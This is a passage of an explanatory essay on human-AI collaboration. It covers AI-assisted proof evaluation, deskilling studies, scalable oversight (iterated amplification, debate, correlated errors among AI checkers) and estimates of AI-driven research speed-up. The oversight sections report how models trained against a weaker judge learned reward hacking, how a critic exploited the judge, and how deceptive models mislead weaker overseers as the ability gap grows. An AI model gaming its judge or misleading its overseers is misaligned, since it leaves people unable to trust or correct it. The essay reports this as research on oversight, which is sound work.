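People could direct the five systems only in advance. Once an attempt had started, nobody could suggest a promising approach or point out a gap. Each system was a program that called one or more AI models, and it got one attempt at each problem. One was GPT-6 Astra with a prompt, while another, ProofCouncil, combined five models from three companies. About 30 experts then reviewed the solutions double blind, scoring them for correctness, clarity and proper credit to earlier work.

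So people supplied the problems, wrote the instructions and judged the results, but did none of the proving. In the previous round, in June 2026, the best model solved six or seven of ten problems, according to *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026). A mathematician might have been able to help with the others, but First Proof doesn't test that. It also doesn't give a fair score for people working alone, because the organisers required that people had already solved every problem. To compare people using AI with people alone and with AI alone, researchers could give mathematicians who hadn't seen the solutions a fixed amount of time on each problem, with and without AI.

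Posing a problem for First Proof is also easier in one respect than choosing one for research, because the person who submits it already knows that it has a short solution. A researcher doesn't know this about an unsolved problem when deciding whether it is worth months of work.

### Skills that people gain or lose

The auditor's skill stayed the same throughout the example, but using AI can change how well people do without it. Professional Go players seem to have improved since 2016, when Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. Shin and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, analysed 5.8 million professional moves made between 1950 and 2021, using a Go program to estimate how good each one was. They found that players made significantly better moves after AI had surpassed them.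 Players also tried new moves more often, and these tended to be better than the new moves players had tried before.

Programs are now much stronger than people, so players who have learned to play more like them have probably improved, although a program's ratings may favour that style. The players made these moves without AI help during the game, so they had kept what they learned, much as the customer-support agents kept some of their gains when their assistant was down. People still can't compete with the best programs in normal play.

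Even so, a program that is much better on average can have weaknesses that people can exploit. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an AI to find ways of beating KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. One of the researchers, an amateur player, learned the strategy this AI had found and then beat KataGo without further help from a computer.

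Doctors who perform colonoscopies may have lost skill after their centres introduced AI. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had begun using AI to highlight possible growths on the screen. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and the three months after its introduction. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

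Relying on the AI may have made the doctors less attentive when they didn't have it. But this was an observational comparison of two periods, so other changes could also explain the fall in their unaided detection rate. The doctors may have been busier, since the total number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, and the later patients may have had fewer adenomas. Detection with AI in the later period was 25.3%, also below the original unaided rate, so something besides a loss of unaided skill may have been involved.

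The colonoscopy figures also show why the lead over an unaided person can be misleading. AI seems to have raised detection by about three percentage points over unaided work in the same period, but detection with AI was still about three points lower than in unaided work before the AI arrived. A growing lead over unaided people could mean that the AI is helping more, or that people have become worse at working without it.

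Go players can study a program's suggestions after a game, try alternatives and then test themselves without it, whereas the doctors had the AI's help while they worked. This suggests that people are more likely to gain skill when they use AI for practice, but comparing two such different activities can't establish that.

### Choosing problems and judging results

Someone who no longer adds anything to a diagnosis or a proof might still be useful in another role, such as choosing problems and judging results. The winners of the 2005 chess tournament were already partly in such a role, since they succeeded by directing their computers well. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) describes a similar opportunity in forecasting. AI now matches top people on ordinary questions, but it isn't clear how well it handles conditional ones, such as how a party's victory would affect the chance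 of a stock-market crash. People could contribute by thinking of useful conditional questions and finding out when to trust the AI's answers.

However, the fact that a person still has a role doesn't show that they add value. A firm may keep people in charge because the law requires it, customers prefer it or nobody has tried the alternative. The person adds value if results get worse when an AI or a simple rule takes over the same role.

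There is a little evidence of this kind. In the inventory game described earlier, people who could only give the AI written guidance every few rounds did no better than the AI alone. Wilson reports that in summer 2026, a team of all 274 Metaculus bots scored −12.1 against the professionals, while the ten best bots scored −0.3. Choosing which AI to trust can therefore matter a great deal, but past accuracy may be enough to make that choice without a person's judgement.

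To test whether people are better than AI at choosing problems, researchers could ask experts, an AI, and experts working with the AI to propose research projects. The same AI system would then carry out all the projects with the same budget. Reviewers who didn't know who had proposed each project could rate the results, and the researchers could check a year or two later which results other people had used. If the experts' involvement led to more useful results, that would be good evidence that they improve the choice of problems.

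Judging results is easier to test. Researchers could plant errors in some of the AI's work, then measure how many errors each reviewer caught and how many sound results each wrongly rejected. These are the f and s of the auditor's formula. The comparison should include AI reviewers, because Wu and colleagues found that AI reviewers could improve on another model's work. It should also account for cost, since the money for an hour of an expert's time could pay for several more AI reviews.

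Researchers would need to repeat either experiment with each new generation of AI. In 2017, Edwards was still winning correspondence games with ideas that engines had missed, but by 2023 he thought new engines had removed nearly all of those opportunities.

Some decisions about which problems to work on also depend on what people want. Researchers can test whether an expert or an AI better predicts which treatment for a disease will work, but whether to spend money on that disease rather than another depends partly on whose suffering people think is most urgent. A patient group may have a right to a say in that decision even if including it doesn't raise any measured score.

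## Whether a person can direct and check ever stronger helpers

Someone who can no longer improve an AI's answers might still be able to direct many copies of it and check their work. If each generation of AI helped people direct and check the next one, what a person can achieve might keep growing without a fixed limit. AI safety researchers have worked on this idea in some detail, because a company needs to be able to tell good work from bad to reliably train an AI to do good work.

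### Iterated amplification

Paul Christiano's version is called *iterated amplification*. In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) proposed it for tasks that are too large for one person to do or judge, such as choosing between two designs for a city's transit system. It works in a cycle:

1. A person splits off a smaller question, such as how much each design would cost.
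2. A copy of the current AI assistant answers it. The person then asks other copies about passenger numbers, likely delays and so on.
3. The person combines the answers into an answer to the original question. This involves value judgements, such as how much a shorter wait is worth.
4. A new model learns to imitate the result, so that it can answer such questions directly.
5. The new model becomes the assistant, and the cycle repeats with harder questions.

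At first, the assistant's answers are random, so the person answers alone and the assistant learns only simple answers. Those answers then help the person with slightly harder questions. To save the person's time, a second model learns how the person splits questions and combines answers, and it produces the training examples.

If every question has five parts and the imitation is perfect, the first new model does as well as one person. The second does as well as a person with five such assistants, or six people in all, and the third does as well as 31 people. The eleventh would match an organisation of about 12 million people, although nobody ever combines more than five answers at a time.

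Real imitation loses something at each stage. If A is the assistant's score, T is the score of a person directing several copies of it, and d is the loss from imperfect imitation, the next assistant scores T − d. It is better than the last one as long as:

T − A > d

The left side is the team's lead over the AI alone, which seemed to shrink in chess as engines improved and was negative in several medical trials. But those teams had only one AI. Several copies might do better than one even if the person adds little, and Christiano and colleagues point out that the collaboration doesn't have to be efficient. If ten copies together do 10% better than one, the new model can still learn from them. They expect the person to become mainly a coordinator and eventually to hand over even the choice of subquestions. The person continues to provide a standard for what counts as a good answer.

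The researchers tested the scheme on five toy tasks, with a short program playing the person's part. In one task, the AI had to work out where an item would end up after the same shuffle was repeated many times. To find its position after 20 shuffles, the AI could find its position after ten, then work out where ten more would move an item from there. The AI learned all five tasks almost as quickly as a model trained on the right answers. It needed between 6,000 and 24,000 examples of how to split a question, while the other model needed tens of millions of worked answers. But the tasks were certain to split cleanly, so the experiment couldn't show whether people can split up real problems.

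Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), doubted that the whole scheme could work. In MIRI's *Challenges to Christiano’s capability amplification proposal*, he objects that Christiano's response to one difficulty tends to make another worse. For example, smaller questions are easier to answer, but there are more of them to get right and more answers to combine. Yudkowsky can't see any single version of the scheme that avoids all the difficulties.

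### When checking is easier than doing the work

Iterated amplification assumes that hard questions can be split into easier ones. The person also has to notice bad answers, which is only practical if checking an answer is easier than producing one. Both assumptions hold for some tasks. For example, an auditor would need months to add up a million invoices, but she could settle a dispute between two AI systems about the total in a few minutes. One system gives the total and a subtotal for each half of the invoices. If the total is wrong, either the subtotals don't add up to it, which she can check herself, or at least one subtotal is wrong. The other system identifies a half whose subtotal it disputes, and the first system splits that half in two and gives a subtotal for each part. After 20 rounds, only one invoice is left, and she can settle the dispute by reading it.

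This is a simple form of *debate*, in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a person or a weaker AI decides between them. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) finds that, in theory, the judge has to inspect only a very small part of the debate, even for complex problems.

The invoices are an easy case because a wrong total always contains a wrong part. A judgement that one line of research is more promising than another may rest on dozens of considerations, none of them clearly false. An AI might also make an argument so complicated that its opponent knows it is wrong but can't show the judge where.

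### How errors build up

Suppose a project has 100 necessary steps, and assistants get each one right 99% of the time. If the errors are independent, the chance that the whole project is right is about 37% (0.99^100). If a checker catches and corrects 90% of the errors, only 0.1% of steps are still wrong, and the chance rises to about 90%.

| Errors the checker catches | Steps still wrong | All 100 steps right | All 1,000 steps right |
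|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 50% | 0.5% | 61% | 0.7% |
| 90% | 0.1% | 90% | 37% |
| 99% | 0.01% | 99% | 90% |

A project ten times as long needs a checker that misses a tenth as large a share of errors. So someone directing assistants on ever larger projects must keep getting better at checking, unless the assistants become more accurate. The checker must also leave correct work alone. If the checker that catches 90% of errors also spoils one correct step in 1,000, the chance of getting all 100 steps right drops from 90% to 82%.

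The checker has to catch the errors that the assistants actually make. Suppose the checker is another AI that repeats each step and is also right 99% of the time. With independent errors, it would miss only 1% of the assistants' errors. But if their errors have a correlation of ρ, and both have an error rate of p, the share it misses is:

p + ρ(1 − p)

With a correlation of 0.1, the checker misses about 11% of the errors, and all 100 steps are right 90% of the time. With a correlation of 1, it misses every error and the chance is back to 37%. (This assumes that two wrong answers always match, as they do on true-or-false questions. Where there are many ways to be wrong, a disagreement might reveal the error.)

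In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) measured such correlations among 15 language models that judged whether claims were true. Under one method of reading the judgements from the models' internal activity, the correlation averaged 0.36 for models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families. In the 100-step example, these figures would give success rates of about 69% and 77%. The models erred far more than 1% of the time, so the correlations might not hold for more reliable models. But it would be risky to assume that a second AI catches 90% of the first one's errors just because it is 99% accurate.

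Choosing a checker from another company hardly helped. In pairs of models from the same family, both models accepted 9.8% of the false claims, compared with 8.9% in pairs from different families, and a second way of reading the judgements slightly reversed the difference. The models' accuracy mattered more. Adding checkers may not help much either. Gorbett and colleagues cite a finding that a panel of nine leading AI judges provided only about as much information as two independent ones.

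As AI improves, AI checkers may share more of the errors they are meant to catch. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, even after allowing for their accuracy. Steyvers and colleagues found that people resemble AI systems less than those systems resemble each other, so a person may catch some errors that every AI checker misses, as long as the work isn't too hard for the person to judge.

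Errors on long tasks aren't independent either. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes how an agent can store a mistaken result and reuse it, so that one error affects several later steps. For a given average error rate, this concentrates the errors in fewer projects, so more projects are free of errors than the 37% in the example. But the projects that do go wrong may go badly wrong and be harder to repair. The amount of checking needed also depends on more than accuracy. In one comparison the paper cites, people had to review 39% of one system's work and 30% of another's to reach the same reliability, although the systems' accuracy differed by only 0.3 points.

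### A million steps without an error

Splitting a task into very small steps can make errors easier to correct. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* with the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The 20-disk version takes 1,048,575 moves. Language models that tried to solve the puzzle in one go failed within a few hundred moves.

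Meyerson and colleagues gave each move to a separate AI agent and asked for answers repeatedly until one answer was k votes ahead of every other. If each vote is right with probability p, and the worst case is a single competing wrong answer, the chance of choosing the right move is:

p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k)

With a p of 99% and a lead of three votes, the system would choose a wrong move about once in a million moves and complete the whole puzzle 34% of the time. With a lead of four, it would complete the puzzle 99% of the time. When tested, the system completed more than a million steps without an error, using relatively small models.

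Voting works this well only if repeated attempts don't keep producing the same wrong answer. The system therefore discarded answers that were badly formatted or showed signs of confusion, because those were more likely to share errors. It also had a precise definition of every step in advance. A researcher choosing the next experiment doesn't have the steps defined in advance, so the result is better evidence about carrying out a plan than about making one.

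### People who split up work or question an unreliable AI

Ought, a research group that worked on splitting up reasoning, tested whether people can judge an argument when each of them sees only a small part of it (Ought, 2020). Experts read film reviews and made true or false claims about them. They supported each claim with subclaims and short quotations, and other experts added quotations against it. A judge saw one step of the argument and estimated how likely it was to hold. Ought accepted a claim only if every step seemed valid.

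The judges classified 69% of the 49 claims correctly when they had subclaims, 65% when they had only quotations and 55% when they saw just the claim. Calling every claim false would have scored 51%. But the researchers chose the rules for combining judgements after seeing the results, and under two other rules accuracy with subclaims was 59% and 55%.

Some of the mistakes came from splitting up the text. In one review, the words "kids" and "brats" seemed to support a claim that the film was about high-school activists. The rest of the review made clear that the words referred to immature adults, but no short quotation did. Judges also often failed to notice that evidence was missing. Ought proposed larger trees and better instructions, which might have helped, but the experiment shows that even a one-page text can be hard to split without losing its meaning.

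In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) let people question an unreliable AI as they liked. The participants answered exam questions on specialised subjects or questions about a long story they had only five minutes to read.

| | Exam questions | Questions about a story |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 57% | 49% |
| AI alone, best method | 66% | 67% |
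| Person with AI | 75% | 77% |
| Four people with AI, voting | 78% | 86% |
| Experts (estimates) | 90% | 94% |

This is clear synergy. Participants learned to trust the AI's facts more than its arithmetic, to ask for quotations they could look up, and to restart the conversation to see if the answer changed. But each group had only four people, after the researchers left out one person from each who had done better alone than the AI did. Those two scored 84% and 89% without help, more than the average participant scored with the AI's help.

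Participants also saw the right answer after each question, which they wouldn't if they were supervising an AI on a problem nobody had solved. Even with this feedback, they were sometimes too confident. When the group vote's confidence was 99%, the highest possible, it was right 81% of the time on the exam questions and 88% on the story.

### Debate and critique

A debate might help the judge because each AI has a reason to point out the other's mistakes. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested this with questions about stories that the judges couldn't read. The debaters could read and quote the stories, and a program confirmed that the quotations were real. For comparison, some judges questioned a single AI adviser, which the researchers assigned to argue for the wrong answer half the time.

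| | AI judge | Human judge |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 48% | 60% |
| One adviser | 54% | 78% |
| Debate | 76% | 88% |

The AI judges became more accurate when debaters were more persuasive, but less accurate when an adviser was. This gives reason to hope that people could supervise stronger AI if the systems argue against each other. But *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that people using AI today are often deciding whether to accept one model's answer, which is closer to having an adviser.

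The judges in this experiment lacked information rather than ability, and debate gave them some of what they were missing. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) covered nine tasks, including mathematics and logic, and found that debate was better than a single adviser on all of them. But when the judge could see everything the debaters could, debate had little or no advantage over letting the judge answer alone.

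*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) suggests why the results vary. In the experiment, weaker models judged stronger models' solutions to programming and logic problems, with or without a critic. The critic clearly helped in three of five pairings. In those three, it was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked its claims instead of just summarising them. Neither condition held in the other two, so the experiment can't show which matters more. Further rounds of debate made no measurable difference, and a single independent critique gave most of the benefit. A person short of time might therefore do nearly as well with one good critique as with a long debate.

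The most recent evidence on people is moderately positive. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked people to choose between two statements about little-known scientific or technological developments. Reading a debate raised their accuracy from 41% to 58%, while a single adviser made no significant difference. When several judges voted, with confident judges' votes counting for more, accuracy rose from 46% to 65%. Guessing would score 50%, so the judges were still wrong too often for anyone to rely on them. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, but Claude Sonnet 4 appeared to get worse.

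People need some knowledge of their own to resist a persuasive falsehood. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), AI was as persuasive when it argued for false claims as for true ones, if people were unsure at the start. It was less able to persuade people of a falsehood when they were already confident of the truth. But confidence is an unreliable defence, because 45% of the answers people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong. The paper suggests that truth may lose more of its advantage as AI becomes more persuasive. Khan and colleagues found the opposite for debate, where a more persuasive opponent was also better at exposing a falsehood.

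During training, an AI rewarded for convincing a judge may learn to exploit the judge's weaknesses. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained a model on mathematics problems with a weaker model as the judge. The model's rewards kept rising while its answers got worse, but adding a critic trained to find faults kept the judge reliable for much longer. The model's best accuracy was 72.6% without the critic, 74.7% with it, and 77.3% when a program checked the answers, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the program.

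The critic could exploit the judge too. Without a word limit, its critiques grew longer and it won almost every time, whether or not the solution was right. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this but also left less room for useful explanation.

### How oversight changes with the gap in ability

Most of these experiments use one or a few pairs of overseer and AI, so they can't show how quickly oversight fails as the AI becomes stronger than its overseer. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) tested many language models of different strengths against each other in debate and three other games, with one model trying to mislead and the other trying to prevent it. It measured ability with Elo ratings, the system used in chess, in which a player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about 91% of the available points.

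In debate, judges did better as their general ability increased, while stronger debaters were not noticeably better at misleading them. This suggests that improving the judge is worthwhile. But for a 400-point gap, the researchers estimated a success rate of only 51.7%, barely above the 50% a judge would get by guessing. In the other games, where guessing almost never works, the estimates were between 9% and 14%, and they fell further for larger gaps.

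These estimates already allow for *nested oversight*, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees a stronger one still. Like iterated amplification, it uses each generation to help with the next. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes a version of iterated amplification in which a person and the current model together inspect the model in training.

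More stages make each gap smaller, but every stage has to succeed. If five stages each work 95% of the time, the chain works about 77% of the time. Engels and colleagues found that extra stages help when the game favours the overseer and can make things worse when it favours the AI.

The exact percentages are unlikely to apply to current systems. The models date from 2025 or earlier, they were following instructions to deceive, and the games were simple. A person acting as the final judge also can't become much more able from one year to the next. The gap between the person and the models will therefore grow unless the person has help that improves at a similar rate, and that help must also be trustworthy.

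### Many ordinary minds or one better mind

How far amplification can go depends partly on what kind of intelligence it produces. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished three forms, summarised in *Superintelligence 5*, from an online reading group on the book:

- A *speed superintelligence* can do what a person can, but much faster. At 1,000 times human speed, it would do a year's thinking in about nine hours.
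- A *collective superintelligence* consists of many smaller intellects working together. Adding more of them or organising them better improves it. According to EA Forum's *Collective superintelligence*, its overall performance has to be far beyond any existing system's in many very general areas.
- A *quality superintelligence* can do intellectual work that people can't do in practice, even if it is no faster than they are.

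Iterated amplification starts by building a collective. Christiano and colleagues argue that this can add a lot of capability, since human organisations often achieve much more than individuals. Copies of an AI should also be easier to organise than people, because they have no office politics and can work one after another on tasks that don't divide into parallel parts.

The disagreement is about problems that are hard to divide into parts. Suppose a proof requires an idea that a typical mathematician has a one in 1,000 chance of finding. If 1,000 mathematicians work independently, the chance that at least one finds it is 63%, and with 5,000 it is over 99%. But if the idea requires someone to keep more in mind at once than any of them can, each one's chance may be zero, and then adding mathematicians won't help. Copies of the same AI may also miss the same ideas, so 5,000 copies could do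 no better than a much smaller number of independent thinkers. Someone also has to recognise the right idea among the wrong ones, which is the problem of selection that Ashby described.

The training step might overcome some of these limits. Christiano and colleagues stress that the new model has to learn only the team's answers, not its method, and might learn to consider a problem as a whole. The team could then produce a model with abilities that none of its members had. But if the model's reasoning no longer divides into steps that a person can follow, the person would have to judge its answers another way, such as by testing them or having another model criticise them.

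## How faster tasks become more research

AI companies already use AI for much of their own work, especially writing code. A rapid loop of AI improving AI can start only if speeding up single tasks like this leads to more research output. A researcher who writes code eight times as fast doesn't do eight times as much research, because she also has to decide what to test, wait for experiments and interpret the results. How much more she achieves depends on how much of her time she spent coding and how useful the extra code is.

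### Amdahl's law

Suppose AI makes a share p of the work s times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged. The work as a whole then gets faster by a factor of:

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

This is *Amdahl's law*, which comes from computing. If coding takes half of a researcher's time and becomes eight times as fast, her work overall goes about 1.8 times as fast. Even if coding took no time at all, her work would go only twice as fast. Licklider's working day had the same kind of limit.

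*When AI builds itself*, Anthropic's account of how it uses its Claude models to develop new ones, reports that human code review became a new bottleneck as Claude wrote more code, much as it did at the firms Chen and Stratton studied. Anthropic now has Claude review every proposed change too. Looking back, the company found that this would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website, so AI can relieve part of a bottleneck it created.

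Researchers have some choice over their mix of code and other work, which Amdahl's law assumes is fixed. A researcher might spend a day working out which of ten analyses is worth running if the code for each takes a long time to write. Once code is quick to write, she can run all ten and skip most of that deliberation. Code has then replaced some of her other work, and her output can more than double.

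### Two formulas for combining code and other work

Economists describe such choices with a *production function*, a formula that turns quantities of inputs into a quantity of output. Let C be the amount of code a researcher produces and O the amount of other work she does, with both equal to 1 before AI. Let β be the share of her time that she spent on code before AI. The most common production function, called Cobb-Douglas, gives her research output as:

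Y = C^β × O^(1−β)

If β is one half, eight times as much code with the same amount of other work produces √8, or about 2.8, times as much research. Each doubling of code raises output by another 41%, so extra code always helps.

The *constant elasticity of substitution* (CES) function is more general:

Y = (β × C^ρ + (1 − β) × O^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here σ is the *elasticity of substitution*, which measures how easily more of one input can make up for less of another. If coding becomes g times as fast and people divide their time in the most productive way, the ratio of code to other work rises by a factor of g^σ. At an elasticity of 0, the ratio never changes, which is the case Amdahl's law describes. As the elasticity approaches 1, the CES function approaches Cobb-Douglas.

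Take a researcher who used to spend 20 hours of a 40-hour week on code, and suppose that coding becomes eight times as fast per hour. The formulas give these results:

| Elasticity | Hours now spent on code | Code produced | Research produced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.4 | 1.8× | 1.8× |
| 0.5 | 10.4 | 4.2× | 2.2× |
| 1 | 20 | 8× | 2.8× |
| 2 | 35.6 | 14.2× | 4.5× |

If code is a poor substitute for other work, the researcher soon has enough of it and spends her time elsewhere, but if it is a good substitute, she spends almost the whole week coding. So if we know only that she codes eight times as fast, the gain in research could be anywhere from 1.8 to 4.5 times.

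### What eight times as much code implies

Anthropic reports that its engineers merged eight times as much code per day into the company's shared codebase in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. This measures the amount of code produced, which is more informative than coding speed.

In a note published by METR in July 2026, Thomas Kwa used it to estimate *researcher uplift*, the factor by which AI raises one researcher's effective output. An uplift of 3 is as useful as every researcher doing everything three times as fast. Kwa assumed that coding took half of researchers' time before AI, that AI helps only with coding, that researchers divide their time in the most productive way, and that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be. Under these assumptions, the Cobb-Douglas estimate is the square root of 8, or 2.83.

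The estimate hardly changes with the elasticity:

| Elasticity | Coding speed per hour | Time now spent on code | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 114× | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23× | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8× | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8× | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2× | 95% | 3.07 |

There are two opposing effects. If code is a good substitute for other work, researchers will have moved time into coding, so a smaller speed-up per hour is enough to explain the eightfold increase. That lowers the estimate. But the additional code is also worth more, which raises it. For elasticities near 1, Kwa shows that the net effect on the natural logarithm of the uplift, U, is approximately:

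change in ln U = β(1 − β) × ((ln M)²/2 − ln M) × (σ − 1)

M is the factor by which code output has grown. The two effects cancel when ln M = 2, or when M is about 7.4. Anthropic's figure of 8 is close to this, so raising the elasticity by 1 changes the estimate by only about 2%.

The estimate is much more sensitive to β, the share of time that researchers used to spend on code. Kwa chose one half because it was roughly the median of the values that people he asked found reasonable. The Cobb-Douglas uplift would be 1.9 if the true share was 30%, and 4.3 if it was 70%.

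The figure of 8 is also evidence about the elasticity. If research needed code and other work in fixed proportions, nobody would have a reason to produce more than twice as much code, however fast coding became. Kwa concludes that the elasticity is probably at least 0.5, since lower values would require coding to be more than 23 times as fast and researchers to spend less than 17% of their time on it. But this assumes that researchers choose sensibly how much code to produce. Someone confident that code can't replace much other work could equally conclude that much of the new code isn't worth having.

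### What 45 times as much code implies

Anthropic reported a far larger increase when it applied to sell shares to the public in October 2026. Its average engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code per day from July to September as in 2024. *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (Europa Press, 2026) quotes an amended filing that gives the same figure.

Anthropic describes the baseline for the factor of 8 as 2024 in one place and as 2021–2025 in another, while Kwa uses 2021–2024. These baselines are similar enough to compare because output per engineer was flat from 2021 to 2024.

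Anthropic's factor of 8 may not match the increase in research. It is based on merged lines of code divided by the number of people who had contributed any code in the previous twelve months. Montoro (2026) points out in *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* that the filing doesn't define a contribution, which could be a line, an edit or a set of changes. The filing also doesn't give the share of AI-written code that goes into use without human changes.

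The size of the jump is another reason for caution. On the older measure, output per person was 2.5 times the baseline in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second. A factor of 45 in the third would mean that output grew more than fivefold that quarter, after growing by 38% in the second. Newer models may have caused some of that growth, but part of it could come from a different way of counting.

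Putting 45 into the same formulas, again with half of the original time on code, gives a much wider range:

| Elasticity | Coding speed per hour | Time now spent on code | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 550× | 4% | 3.7 |
| 0.7 | 116× | 19% | 4.9 |
| 1 | 45× | 50% | 6.7 |
| 1.5 | 27× | 84% | 9.6 |
| 2 | 23× | 96% | 12.2 |

The two effects no longer cancel. Near an elasticity of 1, the estimate is now about 40 times as sensitive to the elasticity as it was at a factor of 8. The top and bottom rows look unlikely, because they would mean that coding is 550 times as fast or that researchers do almost nothing else. But even elasticities between 0.7 and 1.5 give estimates from about 5 to almost 10.

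Anthropic could narrow down the elasticity by measuring how its researchers now divide their time. If they spend about the same share on code as before AI, the elasticity is close to 1, and if they spend much less, it is lower.

### Whether the new code is worth as much as the old

Anthropic calls the eightfold increase "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain. One reason is that AI may use more lines to do the same job. In METR's early-2025 trial, ten programmers completed tasks with and without AI, and added about 1.8 times as many lines when they could use it. With so few people, the true ratio could be anywhere from 1.2 to 2.6. Dividing 8 by 1.8 leaves about 4.4 times as much useful code, and the Cobb-Douglas uplift falls to 2.1.

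Kwa doubts that wordiness explains much more than this. AI already wrote most of Anthropic's code when output per person was 2.5 times the baseline, so the later rise to 8 times can't come mainly from replacing concise human code with wordy AI code. But the code could become more bloated if researchers get so fast that they stop reading it.

People may also produce code they would never have bothered to write by hand. Kwa mentions colleagues at METR who had AI build a diagram of every dependency in a project, or redo a project's entire statistical analysis for a single check. Such code still has some value if people choose their tasks well. Suppose a researcher spends an hour getting AI to build a tool that would have taken 25 hours by hand. If she could have spent that hour writing essential code herself, the tool must be worth at least as much as an hour of that work, which is 4% of the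 25 hours.

That bound fails if people don't choose well how to spend their time. A researcher may spend too much time on code because working with agents is fun, or because her company encourages it. People can also misjudge how much AI helps them, as the programmers in METR's first trial did. The mistake matters more as AI gets faster, because each badly spent hour adds many more lines of code to the count.

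Even without bad choices, AI may help most with the least important code. To allow for this, Kwa modeled low-stakes and high-stakes code separately, as poor substitutes for each other. In this version, if AI makes low-stakes coding eight times as fast, it only doubles the speed of high-stakes coding. The estimated uplift falls to between 2.3 and 2.7, or to between 1.8 and 2.1 after also allowing for wordiness.

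Kwa still thinks that coding agents alone have probably more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers, and considers a factor of 2.5 a reasonable central estimate. Nate Rush, who commented on a draft, also finds a doubling plausible but thinks the note relies too heavily on one measurement. If AI code is 1.5 times as wordy, and half of the code left after adjusting for that has very little value, the eightfold increase in code falls to a factor of 2.7 and the uplift to about 1.6. Rush also worries that some of the increase may come from Anthropic staff who work on products rather than research.

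The figure may also be higher. If AI makes researchers' other work just 1.3 times as fast, the basic estimate rises from 2.8 to 3.2. In a March 2026 survey of 130 people on Anthropic's research teams, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much as they would without AI, although Anthropic thinks the true gain was somewhat lower.

The same doubts apply to the factor of 45, but the errors would have to be much larger to cancel it. Rush's two discounts would reduce the factor to 15, which gives an uplift of about 3.9 under Cobb-Douglas. To bring the uplift down to 2, the count would have to overstate the increase in useful code by a factor of about 11. That isn't impossible if the company changed what it counts, or if agents now write large amounts of code that nobody reads.

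### Adding computing power

Researchers also need chips to run their experiments on. The *R&D speed-up*, the factor by which AI raises the pace of the whole research programme, is therefore usually smaller than researcher uplift. Kwa takes a rough formula from Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher:

pace of research = (researcher uplift)^0.55 × (computing power)^0.45

This is another Cobb-Douglas function, with computing power and researchers' labour as the inputs. If computing power stays the same, an uplift of 2.83 gives an R&D speed-up of 1.77. Doubling the pace of research would take an uplift of about 3.5. This can explain why Anthropic said in April 2026 that the AI-driven acceleration of its progress was "well short of" a doubling, even if its researchers were by then getting more than twice as much done.

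With the factor of 45, the same steps give an R&D speed-up of about 2.8 at face value and 2.1 after Rush's discounts. Both exceed Anthropic's threshold for dramatically accelerated progress, which according to Kwa is a doubling. Yet in the amended filing that Europa Press quotes, Anthropic wrote that it might soon reach that threshold, based on its expectations of future models. If it hasn't reached the threshold yet, either most of the extra code adds little to research or the formula gives too much weight to labour.

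The formula could well be too generous, because Cobb-Douglas puts no limit on what faster researchers can achieve with the same chips. With an elasticity of 0.5 between labour and computing power, and the same weights, an uplift of 2.83 would multiply the pace of research by only 1.55, and even infinitely fast researchers would multiply it by no more than 2.2. But good engineers can find ways to run an experiment with less computing power, so labour can replace chips to some extent.

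In practice, computing power grows too. Kwa estimates that it triples every year, which by itself would multiply the combined research input by about 1.6. If computing power grew eightfold in two years while researcher uplift reached 3.5, the combined input would be 5.1 times its level before AI and the additional chips, but AI would account for only a factor of two. A company could therefore be increasing its research effort very quickly while remaining just below a threshold that counts only the help from AI. Whether progress speeds up as much also depends on how fast further improvements get harder to find.

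### Weak links

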